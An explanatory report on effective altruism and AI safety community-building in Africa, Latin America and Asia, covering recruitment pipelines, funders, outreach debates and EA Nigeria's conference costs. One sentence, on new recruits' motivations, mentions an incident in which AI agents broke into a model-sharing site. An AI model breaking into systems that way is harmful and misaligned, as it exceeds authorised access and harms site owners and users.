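# Effective Altruism Outreach and AI Safety Communities Outside the West

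## Who is building what, and the terms used

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, then donate or choose careers accordingly. It took shape in Britain and the United States around 2010, and most of its members still live in Europe or rich English-speaking countries. Since about 2020, people with ties to the movement have started groups, camps, courses and research fellowships in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Many of these projects now work on AI safety, which means preventing harm from AI systems. Organisers call this recruiting and training "field-building".

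Members call the problems they work on "causes". The main ones are global health and poverty, animal welfare (mostly that of farmed animals), and catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a global scale from, for example, a pandemic, nuclear war or advanced AI. A catastrophic risk is called existential if it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who put these risks first often believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, though some put them first simply because they expect the danger within their own lifetimes.

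Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that surveys the Effective Altruism (EA) movement's members, reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. By 2024 support had spread widely, and for each of the major causes, at least half of respondents thought it deserved significant resources or more. The name "EA group" therefore doesn't indicate whether a group spends its year on malaria, caged hens or AI.

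AI safety grew partly inside this movement, which supplied donors and student recruits, and has since moved partly out of it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the nonprofit behind the movement's main conferences, used to run a mentoring scheme for people who organise AI safety groups at universities. CEA spun the scheme off, and Kairos, a nonprofit that started in mid-2024 to bring people into AI safety, took it over. Open Philanthropy, a US philanthropic funder and a principal backer of both EA and AI safety groups, then handed Kairos the job of paying those student organisers too, as Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* explained. (Open Philanthropy has called itself Coefficient Giving since 2025.)

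The recruits are changing as well. Kairos (2026) reported that many applicants to its programmes trace their interest to recent news, such as the release of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, or the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a site for sharing AI models. Such people can arrive with no previous contact with EA. Funding sources have changed much less. Kairos has just raised $50 million for two years, all of it from Coefficient Giving.

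The field these recruits hope to join is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), one person's estimate, puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 are in technical research.

People also disagree about what "AI safety" covers. In EA-linked groups it chiefly means preventing catastrophic harm from advanced systems, while elsewhere it often includes harms that people already suffer. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to align how they test AI and measure its risks. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who works at the policy research institute Research ICT Africa, replied that Guterres was assuming agreement on what safety means.

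### The path of a recruit

The usual order is an introductory course, a local group, a conference, a camp or bootcamp, a research fellowship and then a job, though few people take every step.

The course typically lasts eight weeks, with some reading and a group discussion each week. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, counted 769 people who finished one of CEA's online courses in 2025 and described a newer version that covers the material in four intensive days. The best-known provider of AI safety courses is BlueDot Impact, which teaches online and runs an invitation-only forum for its participants and discussion leaders. Other groups reuse its material. For example, impactRIO, an AI safety hub at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, models its courses on BlueDot's. An organiser who uses an existing syllabus has little to pay for except discussion leaders, who are often volunteers.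 Participants need a few free hours a week and reasonably good English, the language of most EA writing.

People may join a local group after taking the course, or join one first and take the course there. Members read papers, invite speakers and hold hackathons. Organisers pay for rooms, food and perhaps computing time, and do a great deal of unpaid work, while participants give up evenings. Attendance falls quickly. In the larger of CEA's two support programmes for groups, about 1,500 people came to an introductory event in 2025 and about 700 finished an "introductory fellowship", which is another name for the course. CEA considered about 275 members of those groups highly engaged.

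Conferences are the only step with a published cost per person. CEA organises the larger ones, called EA Global, and supports regional ones, called EAGx, where a local team chooses the programme and the attendees. *EAGxSãoPaulo 2025*, the page for that conference, puts the cost of these events at $500 to $2,000 a person, with EAGx towards the bottom of the range. The São Paulo organisers planned for 300 people over three days, so the event would have cost $150,000 even at the lowest rate. It was the first EAGx in a Portuguese-speaking country, and the organisers aimed to hold 70% of the sessions in Portuguese. Most EAGx events are free to attend, but the selection process favours applicants who already know EA, and attendees pay for their own travel and lodging unless they get one of a limited number of travel grants. The organisers provide letters for visa applicants but don't advise them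 on the process.

"Camp" and "bootcamp" can mean CEA's four-day course, a residential workshop, or a few weeks of technical training. Kairos expected to hold six residential workshops between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. Organisers have to find a venue and bring everyone to it, and participants have to get away from work or classes. Kairos calls these workshops the best method it knows for getting people who have already heard of AI safety to work on it full time. Kairos is judging its own product, though it has backed that judgement by hiring a team to run more workshops.

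In a research fellowship, the recruit works on a project under a mentor. The largest is SPAR, which Kairos runs part-time and remotely. Because it is remote, an extra participant costs little and nobody needs a visa. Participants need months of spare time and, usually, skills that the earlier steps do not teach. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept somewhat more than 500 people, around one in twelve applicants.

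Kairos identified around 80 people who had gone from its programmes into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for where past participants now work, and staff checked each case by hand. Kairos had supported more than 800 people through SPAR alone by autumn 2025, so perhaps one participant in ten has made the move, probably fewer. It is harder to say how many would have done so anyway. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Kairos believes its own is large, because many of the 80 had dealt with no other organisation in the field and because of surveys it runs before and after each programme. It did not compare the 80 with similar people it had turned away.

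In 2025, CEA counted 58,000 people who took a first step (reading three pages of its website is enough), 10,000 who engaged repeatedly, 4,900 who seemed to be starting to act on EA ideas, and about 2,700 recent participants in jobs it regards as high-impact. CEA did not track the same people through these stages, so the ratios between the counts are not success rates. The last figure is also partly a projection, because its data ended in November. When asked whether CEA had assessed its effect on careers, Rory Fenton, who had joined a month earlier to build up its evaluation work, said this was a top priority and that he was still familiarising himself with the work. CEA is the best-staffed organisation in the movement and has only begun to measure this, so it would be unreasonable to expect a volunteer group in Lagos or Bogotá to have done so.

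### Funders and providers

A few organizations support many groups that otherwise have little in common. Coefficient Giving is the largest by far. CEA mostly provides services (conferences, courses, support for groups), on which it spent $21.8 million in 2025, including the running costs of EA Funds but not its grants. EA Funds is a set of grant-making funds, one of which, the EA Infrastructure Fund, pays for work that builds the movement.

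Manifund is a platform where people publicly post a project and its budget, and anyone can contribute money. Its listing *2024 version of the EA Survey* was a request for the remaining half of the survey's cost. The EA Infrastructure Fund had covered the first half, more or less on the condition that somebody else valued the survey enough to contribute. A group with no personal contacts among the large funders can at least ask for money through a public listing.

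Apart Research holds regular hackathons, short contests in which teams build or test something related to AI safety. Participants keep in touch between events on an online chat server. A local group can host a site for a hackathon without having to design the contest.

### Where the people are

The latest EA Survey dates from the end of 2024. Rethink Priorities (2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with EA or had any contact with its community, "however loosely", and 2,078 people responded. According to Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, and 32% in the rest of Europe. The remaining 20% lived elsewhere, with Canada and Australia together accounting for nearly 9% of all respondents.

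In reply to a reader's question, the survey team said that about 7% of respondents, or some 145 people, were in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). About half of these were in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. The remaining 70 or so were spread across all other LMICs, including Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Colombia. Another reader pointed out that Estonia alone, with a little over a million inhabitants, had 1.9% of respondents.

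Estonia's share is also a reason to treat such numbers with caution. Elsey and Moss warn that in a small community, a group leader who urges everyone to fill in the survey can change a country's share substantially. Nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so nobody can check how representative the sample is, and people with weak ties to EA are probably less likely to respond. The shares are also based on where people live now. Of the respondents living in Britain, 34.1% came from another country, and a Kenyan who found EA in Nairobi and then moved to London counts towards Britain's share.

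Only 21.9% of American respondents and 25.8% of British ones belonged to a local group, compared with 40% to 80% in many other countries. The same group-leader effect explains part of this difference. But where the community is young, the local group may be nearly the whole community, and when its organiser leaves, there are no employers or earlier members around it to keep it going.

AI safety groups are concentrated in much the same way. The website AISafety.com keeps a directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, which on 30 March 2026 contained 145 local groups that belong to a particular place:

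| Region | Local groups |
|---|---|
| Europe | 52 |
| United States | 43 |
| Asia | 18 |
| Oceania | 10 |
| Latin America | 9 |
| Canada | 8 |
| Africa | 5 |

Ten of the 145 entries are labeled "inactive". Three of the five African entries are student groups at Nigerian universities, and the other two are AI Safety South Africa and AI Safety East Africa. Australia and New Zealand together have more groups than Latin America.

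A directory like this counts a student club without a website and an organisation with staff and an office as one group each. It also depends on who reports to it. Robertson asked readers to write in about missing groups when announcing the site's map of communities in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*. A group that works in Portuguese or Mandarin and has no contact with the English-speaking field could easily be left out.

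The larger gap is research done outside such groups, which makes up most of the AI safety work in China. Mainland China has only one entry in the directory, but Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to 588 English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024, close behind Carnegie Mellon's 646, according to *AI safety* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO is a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research. Its *The state of global AI safety research* notes that Chinese organisations are less prominent in safety than in other branches of AI research.

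Counts by location also miss remote programmes, through which a student in a city with no group can still reach a mentor. In the autumn of 2025, Kairos was supporting group organisers at universities in 11 countries, while SPAR participants lived in 55.

### "LMIC", "Global South" and "non-Western"

Writers on this subject use these three terms almost interchangeably, and they do not pick out the same countries.

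The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, defines low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) as those below the World Bank's high-income threshold, which was $12,696 of gross national income per person in 2020. The list of LMICs changes as the World Bank revises the threshold and countries' incomes grow. China was below the threshold in 2020, and the EA Survey team counts it as an LMIC. Singapore's income is far too high for it to qualify.

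"Global South" is a political grouping more than an economic one. It usually means Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia, and some people prefer "Global Majority" for roughly the same places. Singapore can qualify despite its wealth because it belongs to the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. China often presents itself as part of the Global South too, though few other members could match its AI companies and laboratories. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, divides the group into types by AI capability, with Pacific island states and Caribbean nations as examples of one type. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* describes the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which joins research institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America that want to evaluate what AI does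 in their own languages and conditions.

"Non-Western" is the loosest of the three terms. It covers China and Singapore, and also Japan, which is neither poor nor southern. It fits Latin America badly because many Brazilians and Argentines consider their countries Western.

The choice of term changes the result, because an average for "Asia" or "the Global South" would hide differences between countries. In ETO's count of safety articles, authors in Singapore contributed to 165 and authors in India to 100, though Singapore is a small rich state and India has well over a billion people. The EA Forum uses none of the three terms in its label for posts on this kind of work. Its *Global outreach* tag covers community-building wherever few EA communities exist so far, and includes posts from Hungary and Finland as well as Kenya, Nepal and the Philippines.

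## The debate over whether to recruit outside the main centres

The debate is about money and timing. Hardly anyone in the movement argues that people outside Britain and America shouldn't join it. One question is whether a funder who can pay for one more organiser should choose one in Nairobi or one at Oxford. Another is whether a group that starts this year in a new language would help or hinder a better group that might start in that language five years later.

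People who favour wide outreach think there is a lot of talent nobody has looked for, and that the movement can learn about a new country even from a failed project. They also want the movement to influence more governments and gain perspectives it lacks. People who favour focusing on the main centres reply that influence and expertise are concentrated in a few cities, and that early mistakes in a new place are hard to undo.

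### Translation and first impressions

The best-known case for waiting is Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice based on EA principles. He had spent a year looking into how EA might develop in China, and had also lived there for almost a year. This made him very cautious about translating EA material into Chinese or promoting it widely in China, and he thought many of his reasons applied to other languages too.

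He worried most about "lock-in". Old articles stay online and first impressions last, so a wrong message in a new country could harm years of later work. 80,000 Hours, for example, had become known for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Many people still thought this was the charity's main message, though its staff had said many times that it usually wasn't the best option. In China, a wrong message might also attract the censors.

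Translation is also difficult. The first, literal Chinese translation of "effective altruism" implied a lot of self-sacrifice and sounded foreign. It also sounded like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. One translation of "existential risk" differs by a single character from the Chinese title of a computer game. Examples from English material also work less well in China. The material quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, but a Chinese reader might respond better to Mozi, who wrote about "universal concern" around 400 BC. It recommends charities that work in Africa, but few Chinese donors give abroad. Some of the English originals were also out of date. *Doing Good Better*, the introduction by the philosopher William MacAskill, focused on donations and global health, while by 2018 Todd's circle put more weight on careers and catastrophic risks.

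So he proposed that organisers start by talking with friends, members who already spoke the language, and their contacts. Once they had about 100 people, they could test written material on them before publishing. He preferred books and podcasts, which leave room for detail. He expected this to produce more a local movement with its own texts than a translation of the English one. He guessed that French was relatively safe, and that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest.

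David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, replied that most of this was an argument against publicity, not translation. The group leaders he knew wanted a few texts in their own language for their members, who otherwise struggled through English or read nothing. If the standard book was out of date, he argued, somebody should write a new one. He added that people who write local material from scratch may stray further from the original ideas than a translator would. Todd answered that in practice people who translate go on to publish widely.

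Two European groups drew opposite lessons from their history. A member of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which built up EA in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with Todd. The introductory books by MacAskill and Singer had come out in German, but much of the advanced material existed only in English. Journalists kept asking about donations, and many of their articles quoted Singer's views on infanticide.

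An organiser of the Czech association thought that his group might not exist if it had waited, because the people able to found it could also do machine learning research or start a company, and might well have done that instead. Building ties with the English-speaking core first, as Todd wanted, also cost money. Even with a large discount on the fee, a trip to the EAGx conference in Oxford would have cost the organiser more than a month's disposable income if he had relied on his academic salary alone. He also hoped that new countries would produce better versions of EA that could spread back to the centre. As a compromise, he proposed starting in small countries, where a failure does limited damage.

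Todd asked the organiser how accurately the Czech press had described EA and whether the group had put off anyone important. He said the press had done reasonably well, with one exception, but that the second question was complicated and he didn't want to discuss it in public. An answer would have been some of the only direct evidence on lock-in in the exchange.

A Chinese reader broadly agreed with the post but saw a problem with its alternative, quiet personal recruitment. The reader's missionary friends had reported that, ten years earlier, the police watched their activities closely, kept gatherings under 20 people and sometimes harassed them. If the police treat EA organisers the same way, recruiting like this in China carries a risk that a website may not.

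In January 2022 Todd partly changed his mind. He stood by the argument for China, Russia and Arabic-speaking countries, but thought he might have been too negative about smaller countries that are culturally closer. He also wished he had stressed how important it is to reach people in new languages. By then he advised building a capable team of native speakers and funding it heavily, instead of scattering small efforts.

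The German experience is weaker evidence for lock-in than it seems, because much the same misunderstanding, that EA is about giving to charity, took hold in Britain and America, where nobody had to translate anything. The cause may be the books or the habits of journalists rather than the haste. Members do change their minds, as the drift away from global health in the movement's own surveys shows, but outsiders may be slower to. Researchers could test this by asking journalists and newcomers what they think EA is, in countries where groups published early and in countries where they waited, and asking again some years later to see whether any difference lasts.

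### "Global EA" and "narrow EA"

Todd argued about when to expand. Kaleem (2023), in *An Elephant in the Community Building room*, asked whether the movement should fund expansion at all and wanted funders to state their strategy openly. He grew up in South Africa, moved to the United States for university in 2016, and had worked on EA groups there, at times as a contractor for CEA.

He describes two strategies. Under "global EA", organisers spread the ideas as widely as they can, because anyone anywhere might do far more good than they otherwise would. They start groups in countries that aren't major centres of power, and at universities outside the world's top 100 or 200. Under "narrow EA", organisers look for the few people who have, or may gain, great influence, and try to persuade them to use it well.

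Kaleem used to believe strongly in the global strategy but had unhappily come to favour the narrow one. A few people hold most of the world's power, and money for building the movement is limited. Flying someone from South Africa or India to a conference in Britain or America often costs about four times as much as a local attendee's travel, and somebody has to sponsor the visa. The movement is also nowhere near running out of possible recruits in Britain and America. As donors turn towards AI and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological attacks), he thought people from poorer countries would find it harder to contribute cost-effectively, because of past inequalities in development. He counted himself as part of the waste, writing that someone from Boston could have done his work just as well.

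He admitted that he had little data, that he might be undervaluing diversity, and that the choice between two strategies might be a false one. He said he hoped readers would prove him wrong, and many tried to.

The argument about travel costs was the easiest to criticise. One reader estimated that moving to another country costs $5,000 to $100,000 once, while the person who moves might do useful work for a lifetime. Another pointed out that vetting and hiring a local might well cost more than the flight, and argued that if the price of a plane ticket determines whether the work is worth funding, the work can't be worth much, in Boston or anywhere else. This seems right for somebody who moves abroad to take a job, but it is less convincing for conference guests, most of whom will never take one.

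A third reader suggested holding the conferences elsewhere, and Kaleem said that most of the ten or so EAGx events a year already took place outside Britain and America. But senior people mostly go to the larger EA Global conferences, so a cheap local conference saves money by leaving out many of the people newcomers most need to meet.

A forum user called freedomandutility made the fullest case for the global strategy, on grounds other than fairness. The user argued that people's upbringing shapes which causes they think important, so a movement drawn from many cultures should make fewer mistakes in choosing causes and be harder for selfish elites to capture. Work on health, farmed animals or biosecurity in a country also takes local knowledge and influence, and money buys more organising in Delhi than in Britain. Very small countries have a seat in international organisations, so a few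 well-placed officials there could matter a lot. Another reader, who described himself as firmly on the narrow side, called this last point very good and new to him. But freedomandutility would still put Oxford and Harvard first, and proposed putting Delhi and Nairobi ahead of British universities such as Durham, Bristol and Edinburgh, which is a much smaller disagreement with Kaleem than the two labels suggest.

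Part of the remaining disagreement is about timing. If Nigeria becomes a great power within 50 years, as one reader imagined, starting a community there now could be an excellent investment. That prospect matters little to someone who expects the decisive events in AI within a few years.

James Herbert, a commenter on the post, also objected on principle. He thought it might be unethical for a small group to try to guide society without wider participation, however effective the group is. Chris Leong replied that in a real emergency, almost nobody would let disaster happen just because the people able to act weren't diverse enough. Herbert accepted the point but was wary of it, because people who are certain enough of an emergency can justify almost anything.

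Data can't settle Herbert's worry about legitimacy, but it could help answer the question of cost. A funder could publish what it spent on groups in Oxford and in Nairobi, and how many people in each place did useful work that they otherwise wouldn't have done. Nobody in the discussion had such figures, though CEA would be well placed to collect them. Testing the argument about small countries would require an example of a vote or a treaty clause that went differently because a member worked in one of those governments.

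### Growth, crisis and the mainstream

Renan Araujo is a Brazilian who co-founded Condor Camp, a search for talented university students in Brazil. In a 2023 post, he divided the recent history of AI safety field-building in LMICs into three phases. He used "LMIC" to mean a developing country with practically no AI safety community.

The growth phase lasted until November 2022. Funding for experiments was easy to get, and many projects in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) were experimental. Bright generalists from EA led them, often without knowing much about AI. They usually presented AI safety as part of longtermism, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but talk of future generations was poorly received where present needs were obvious. Araujo and others learned to talk instead about how rare disasters affect ordinary life, such as COVID's disruption of schools and hospitals. Araujo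 thought the stakes were low at that point. The projects found some talented people and showed what worked.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The money he had promised disappeared, and other funders became slower and more cautious for a time. Araujo thought experimental projects suffered most, including many of those in LMICs. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent members made things worse. He heard reports from Brazil, India and Mexico that professors were warning students away from AI safety, describing it as something like a doomsday cult.

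He also explains why the same shock did more damage in poorer countries. A young organiser there is more likely to be helping with the family's bills and to feel that life will offer only a few chances, so they can't easily spend six months waiting for a funder to recover. Some projects eventually got their money, but by then the people who were going to run them had moved on or could no longer face the uncertainty. Others used the pause to study and plan, and he singled out some organisers in India for doing this well. During those months, he had written a memo calling for AI safety field-building to slow down worldwide.

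Araujo's evidence for this is his own work and his conversations with dozens of organisers. His account is believable, but he doesn't say how many projects closed. Lists of grants by country before and after November 2022 would show whether LMIC projects lost more funding than small projects elsewhere.

The third phase began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ChatGPT had already made people curious about AI, and after the letter extreme risks were much easier to discuss. These risks reached the national news in Brazil when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke out about them. Funding was slowly returning for projects that met a higher standard, which Araujo wanted to maintain for several reasons.

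One concern about recruiting outside the main centres was "poisoning the well". If a volunteer group came badly prepared to a meeting with an official, the official might decide that AI safety people are amateurs and turn to one of the many other interest groups. The country may then settle on a poor policy before anyone gets a second chance.

Another concern was that recruits may end up in "capabilities research", which makes AI systems more powerful instead of safer. Araujo had recently met people who accepted the arguments about risk, left a low- or middle-income country for a fellowship abroad, and ended up doing capabilities research at AI companies, though he admitted that the line between capabilities and safety research is often unclear. Governments could also put capabilities ahead of safety. Brazilian presidents of left and right have treated environmental protection as a luxury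 for rich countries, and he expected many developing countries to focus on catching up in AI. Organisers can appeal to that wish to get a hearing for safety, but they may end up helping to speed up AI development.

He also suspected that the most talented people would find international opportunities without a local programme, in which case the programme would achieve little. Weak research also makes good research harder to find.

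He therefore advised newcomers to start small by studying with a few colleagues, advertising little, and asking experienced people for criticism early. They should approach policymakers only after that had gone well. He thought those who wanted to begin with a think tank were mostly making a mistake. He also acknowledged that he might be too cautious or not cautious enough. It might be better to move fast while the public was listening, or the whole effort might do more to advance AI than to make it safe.

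Three years later, several of these judgments hold up. AI safety has continued to separate from EA, public attention has lasted, and applications to fellowships such as Kairos' SPAR have risen steeply. The field did get crowded, with professionals as well as amateurs. Research ICT Africa and the institutions in the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI have their own views on what safety should cover, and governments can go to them for advice. Funding has also returned, but from very few sources. Kairos relies on Coefficient Giving, and a programme that depends on one donor can still lose its funding if that donor runs into trouble.

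His warnings are harder to assess. Kairos counts former participants who work in AI safety, but not those who went elsewhere. Testing the fear about capabilities research would require tracing the others and deciding how to classify safety researchers at companies that also build the most powerful models.

Whether talented people would have succeeded without a local group is just as uncertain. Araujo suspects they would have, and remote fellowships such as SPAR make this more plausible. But SPAR rejects most applicants, and some people may need a local group to reach its standard. A programme with more good applicants than places could test this by admitting some of them by lottery and tracking both those admitted and those turned away for a few years. Officials put off by a bad meeting have no reason to announce it, so the only way to learn how common this is would be to interview officials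 in private, country by country.

### Recipients and participants

The arguments so far concern which educated people to recruit. Anthony Kalulu objects that the poor themselves have no part in the movement except to receive its help. He is a farmer in Busoga, a very poor region of eastern Uganda, where he founded a small nonprofit, the Uganda Community Farm. He wrote an essay about EA in December 2022, and Sevilla (2022) posted long extracts from it on the EA Forum in *Effective altruism is worse than traditional philanthropy in the way it excludes*.

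Kalulu argues that EA shuts out groups run by poor people even more completely than older philanthropy did. It tells donors to give only to a short list of charities, all Western, that evaluators such as GiveWell have approved, and groups run by poor people can't get on the list. He says the approved charities hand out things that don't last, such as mosquito nets, or grants of $100 for three people to share. In his own region, one of these charities helps farmers grow maize. He writes that every household that depends on maize is still poor, while sugarcane, which no charity has ever supported, now covers the villages and at least brings in some income.

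Anthony Kalulu criticised the aid business in general before he criticised EA. His list *Writings by UCF founder Anthony Kalulu* includes a 2021 Guardian article about how both white and black people ignore his advice on poverty. Truthdig's *Giving Altruism a Bad Name* takes up his argument for paying local organisations directly, on the grounds that local people know what causes poverty in their own region.

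Forum readers disputed much of this. Bed nets are meant to stop children dying of malaria, but parents can't know which children would have died without one, so they can't see when a net has worked. The sums are also small. One reader estimated that the main EA-backed charities had spent $1 billion to $2 billion in their whole history, or $2 to $4 for each extremely poor person, and most of the poor could hardly have noticed. GiveDirectly, a charity that EA donors have long supported, gives poor people cash to spend as they like.

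One reader's defence was that GiveWell had surveyed people in Africa to check how it weighs saving a life against raising an income, but this failed when Karthik Tadepalli looked up the weights. In 2020 GiveWell based 60% of its weighting on its donors' views, 10% on an earlier set of weights representing its staff's views, and 30% on a standard measure of years of life lost, used partly as a proxy for the survey. Many respondents had valued a life at more than $10 million, so GiveWell didn't trust the survey answers and did not use them directly.

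Kalulu has a point about who decides, but the survey doesn't support his view of what to fund. About 35% of respondents preferred saving lives to any amount of cash offered. If GiveWell had followed their preferences, it would have put more weight on preventing deaths, and so on nets, and less on the markets for crops that he wants. The respondents were in Ghana and Kenya, and farmers in Busoga may think differently. The independent surveys Sevilla suggested, of the people whom charities try to help, could show whether they do.

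Nick Laing, a New Zealander who had lived in northern Uganda for ten years, was more sympathetic than most. He thought Kalulu argued from theory and ignored the evidence from trials, which he blamed on universities that can't afford access to research. But he agreed that EA's standard of proof favours big organisations, since only they can pay for large studies. He added that Ugandans rarely criticise charities in public because they can lose their jobs for it, whereas he, as a foreigner, could say what he liked.

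In April 2024 Kalulu joined the forum and made his own appeal for £339,403 to buy a plant that would clean, dry and store grain, so that farmers in two districts could sell white sorghum to large buyers. Readers asked for a cost-effectiveness analysis, and one said that the same money spent on mosquito nets would save about 61 lives.

Another reader objected that nobody did this calculation for insiders. EA funders had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, to host conferences, at a price that would have saved about 2,700 lives by the same method. They had also paid $28,000 to print Harry Potter fan fiction for mathematics students. Others replied that the money for those projects was meant for a different purpose and that their effects are much harder to estimate. Both points are true, but they mean the poor farmer had to meet a stricter test than the conference organisers did.

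The caution had some basis. The quoted price left out installation and much else, and the full cost would have been about $814,000. Three forum readers gave about $2,200 in total, which went to the sorghum work. The plant still had no funding in March 2026, when Kalulu told supporters in *Dear friends of the UCF* (2026) that work had been at a standstill in 2025. He also conceded that giving farmers free seed and equipment wasn't sustainable unless they had somewhere to sell the crop.

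More of what Kaleem calls global recruitment wouldn't do much for Kalulu. It reaches students with good English and free evenings, perhaps in Kampala, but a farmer in Busoga would have almost as little influence on decisions as before. Kalulu wants money for organisations like his, and donors could test whether they would do more good that way. One reader in 2022 proposed giving about $3,000 each to 6,000 local charities chosen at random, or about $18 million in total. Researchers could then compare incomes in the charities' villages with incomes in similar villages where GiveDirectly had handed out the same amount in cash. Laing made a cheaper suggestion, which was to fund ten promising local groups in the hope that one proves both effective and able to grow.

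## Nigeria: a national effective altruism group

Yusuf, who founded EA Nigeria in 2020 and now chairs its board, has also worked for two charities that EA donors support. New Incentives gives parents in northern Nigeria small cash payments for having their babies vaccinated, and Family Empowerment Media broadcasts radio programmes about family planning. Members of new EA groups usually have to look abroad for jobs at organisations the movement funds, but Nigeria has some of these jobs, at least in health.

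In 2023 the group registered as a nonprofit under the name Impactful Altruism Initiative. It considered using its new legal status to receive grants for people whose own projects weren't registered, which would spare them the paperwork.

### A year's work and what it cost

The group was still small that year. It ran the eight-week introductory course three times, and 28 of the 78 applicants finished. Another 95 people applied for the annual retreat, which had room for 28. The team held four workshops, on subjects such as research and career planning, and kept a weekly list of jobs, courses and scholarships open to Nigerians. It counted 42 new members who met its criteria. From September, the team's combined time equalled three quarters of a full-time job. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid the part-time staff, and CEA also supported the group.

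The group's university outreach went badly in 2023. A book club at Bayero University in Kano ran twice, but the group recruited only four students at the University of Nigeria in Nsukka and found no promising recruits on a visit to Nile University in Abuja. The organisers blamed a lack of interest in extracurricular study and concluded that student groups should form on their own. Later results suggest this was too pessimistic. In 2024, more students than expected applied to the group's first conference, especially from Kano, where the organisers thought the book club had helped. In 2025, 48 students came to an event at a university in Bauchi. Ahmadu Bello University now has an EA group, and postgraduates at Plateau State University have an EA fellowship.

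EA Nigeria has received outside money in small amounts. Open Philanthropy's *EA Nigeria — Community-building Projects* (2024) records a grant of $9,293, awarded that November. The grant investigator had learned of the group through Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors who fund work one step removed from direct aid, such as recruiting people or raising money for charities. The grant came from Open Philanthropy's programme for effective giving and careers, which is part of its global health work and separate from its funding for AI safety groups. The same programme gave Dartmouth, an American university, $134,200 for a one-year trial of a fellowship for economics PhD students.

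Daniel Elabi, who handles the group's operations, raised roughly $1,350 on Manifund for a meetup in Abuja. The meetup took place in March 2025 and cost $376.90 for 28 people, or about $13 each. Of this, $129 went to the hall, $125 to refunding 20 people's transport, and most of the rest to snacks and drinks. The team then spent much of the remaining Manifund money on the Bauchi event and on meetups in Lagos and Kano.

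Eleven of the 13 people who gave feedback in Abuja said the meetup had made them reconsider their careers. But 15 others didn't answer, and people can easily say this at the end of a pleasant day. Elabi also reported that two newcomers had met the membership criteria and were joining, which is a more modest result but a better guide to what a $377 event can do.

### Two conferences in Abuja

EA Nigeria held its first conference, a two-day summit, in September 2024 with $25,000 from CEA's events team. A member of that team wrote that the organisers had needed very little help, and that attendees were more willing to recommend the summit than those at any earlier event on record, though small events tend to score higher. Their willingness to recommend it averaged 9.7 out of 10, from 61 responses. South Africa's first EA summit, a month later, had 52 attendees, according to *Retrospective for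 Inaugural EA SA Summit 2024*, although the community there had started two years before Nigeria's.

EAGxNigeria followed in July 2025. It was the largest EA conference the region had seen, and about twice the size of the summit.

| | Summit, September 2024 | EAGxNigeria, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 472 | 917 |
| Accepted | 170 | 443 |
| Attended | 136 | 290 |
| Total cost, including travel support | $24,611 | $125,113 |
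| Cost per attendee | $180 | $431 |
| Organisers' hours | 316 | 1,692 |

The total for 2025 is the sum of two costs reported in *Retrospective on the first-ever EAGxNigeria, 2025* (EA Nigeria, Elabi and colleagues, 2025): $61,459 for the event, including staff, and $63,654 for travel support. For 290 attendees, that is $431 each, or $212 without travel support. The same report elsewhere puts attendance at 295, which would lower the cost with travel support to $424 each.

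Even with travel included, $431 is below the $500 that the page for EAGxSãoPaulo gives as the low end for such conferences. It is also far below the price of flying someone from Abuja to London, the comparison that worried Kaleem. The drawback is that newcomers could meet few people from the main EA organisations abroad. The organisers accepted 325 people from Nigeria and 56 from Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, but only 15 from Britain and the United States combined. Most speakers came from the region and all of them did work relevant to it, so newcomers could meet people who knew how a Nigerian ministry works.

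The organisers had planned for 200 people but accepted more than twice as many because they thought the applications were good. About a third of those accepted did not come, compared with a fifth in 2024. The high interest is encouraging, but some applicants may not have been interested in EA in particular. Yusuf has written that some Nigerians who come to the group are looking for opportunities of any kind. A free conference with travel support would attract them too.

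Holding a standard EA event in Abuja also took some adjustment. Churches rent many of the large halls for Sunday services, which ruled out most venues for a three-day weekend conference. The caterers had never made vegan meals, which EA conferences usually serve because of the movement's concern for farmed animals. Attendees complained that there was too little food and that some was too spicy, and the caterers improved it.

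#### What the organisers counted

The EAGxNigeria conference app recorded 422 confirmed one-to-one meetings, and 208 attendees had at least one. Four people signed a pledge with the organisation Giving What We Can to donate 10% of their income, and 14 signed its trial pledge, a smaller or shorter commitment. Giving What We Can's *What I learned about effective giving in Nigeria* (2025) gives the total number of pledges as 19, not 18. It also says that only one of the organisation's more than 10,000 members was Nigerian before the conference.

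Other results are self-reported. Survey respondents said they made about 11 new connections each and considered about six of them impactful. About half of the attendees answered whether they would recommend the conference. Those who enjoyed it were probably more likely to respond, so the averages may overstate how well it went.

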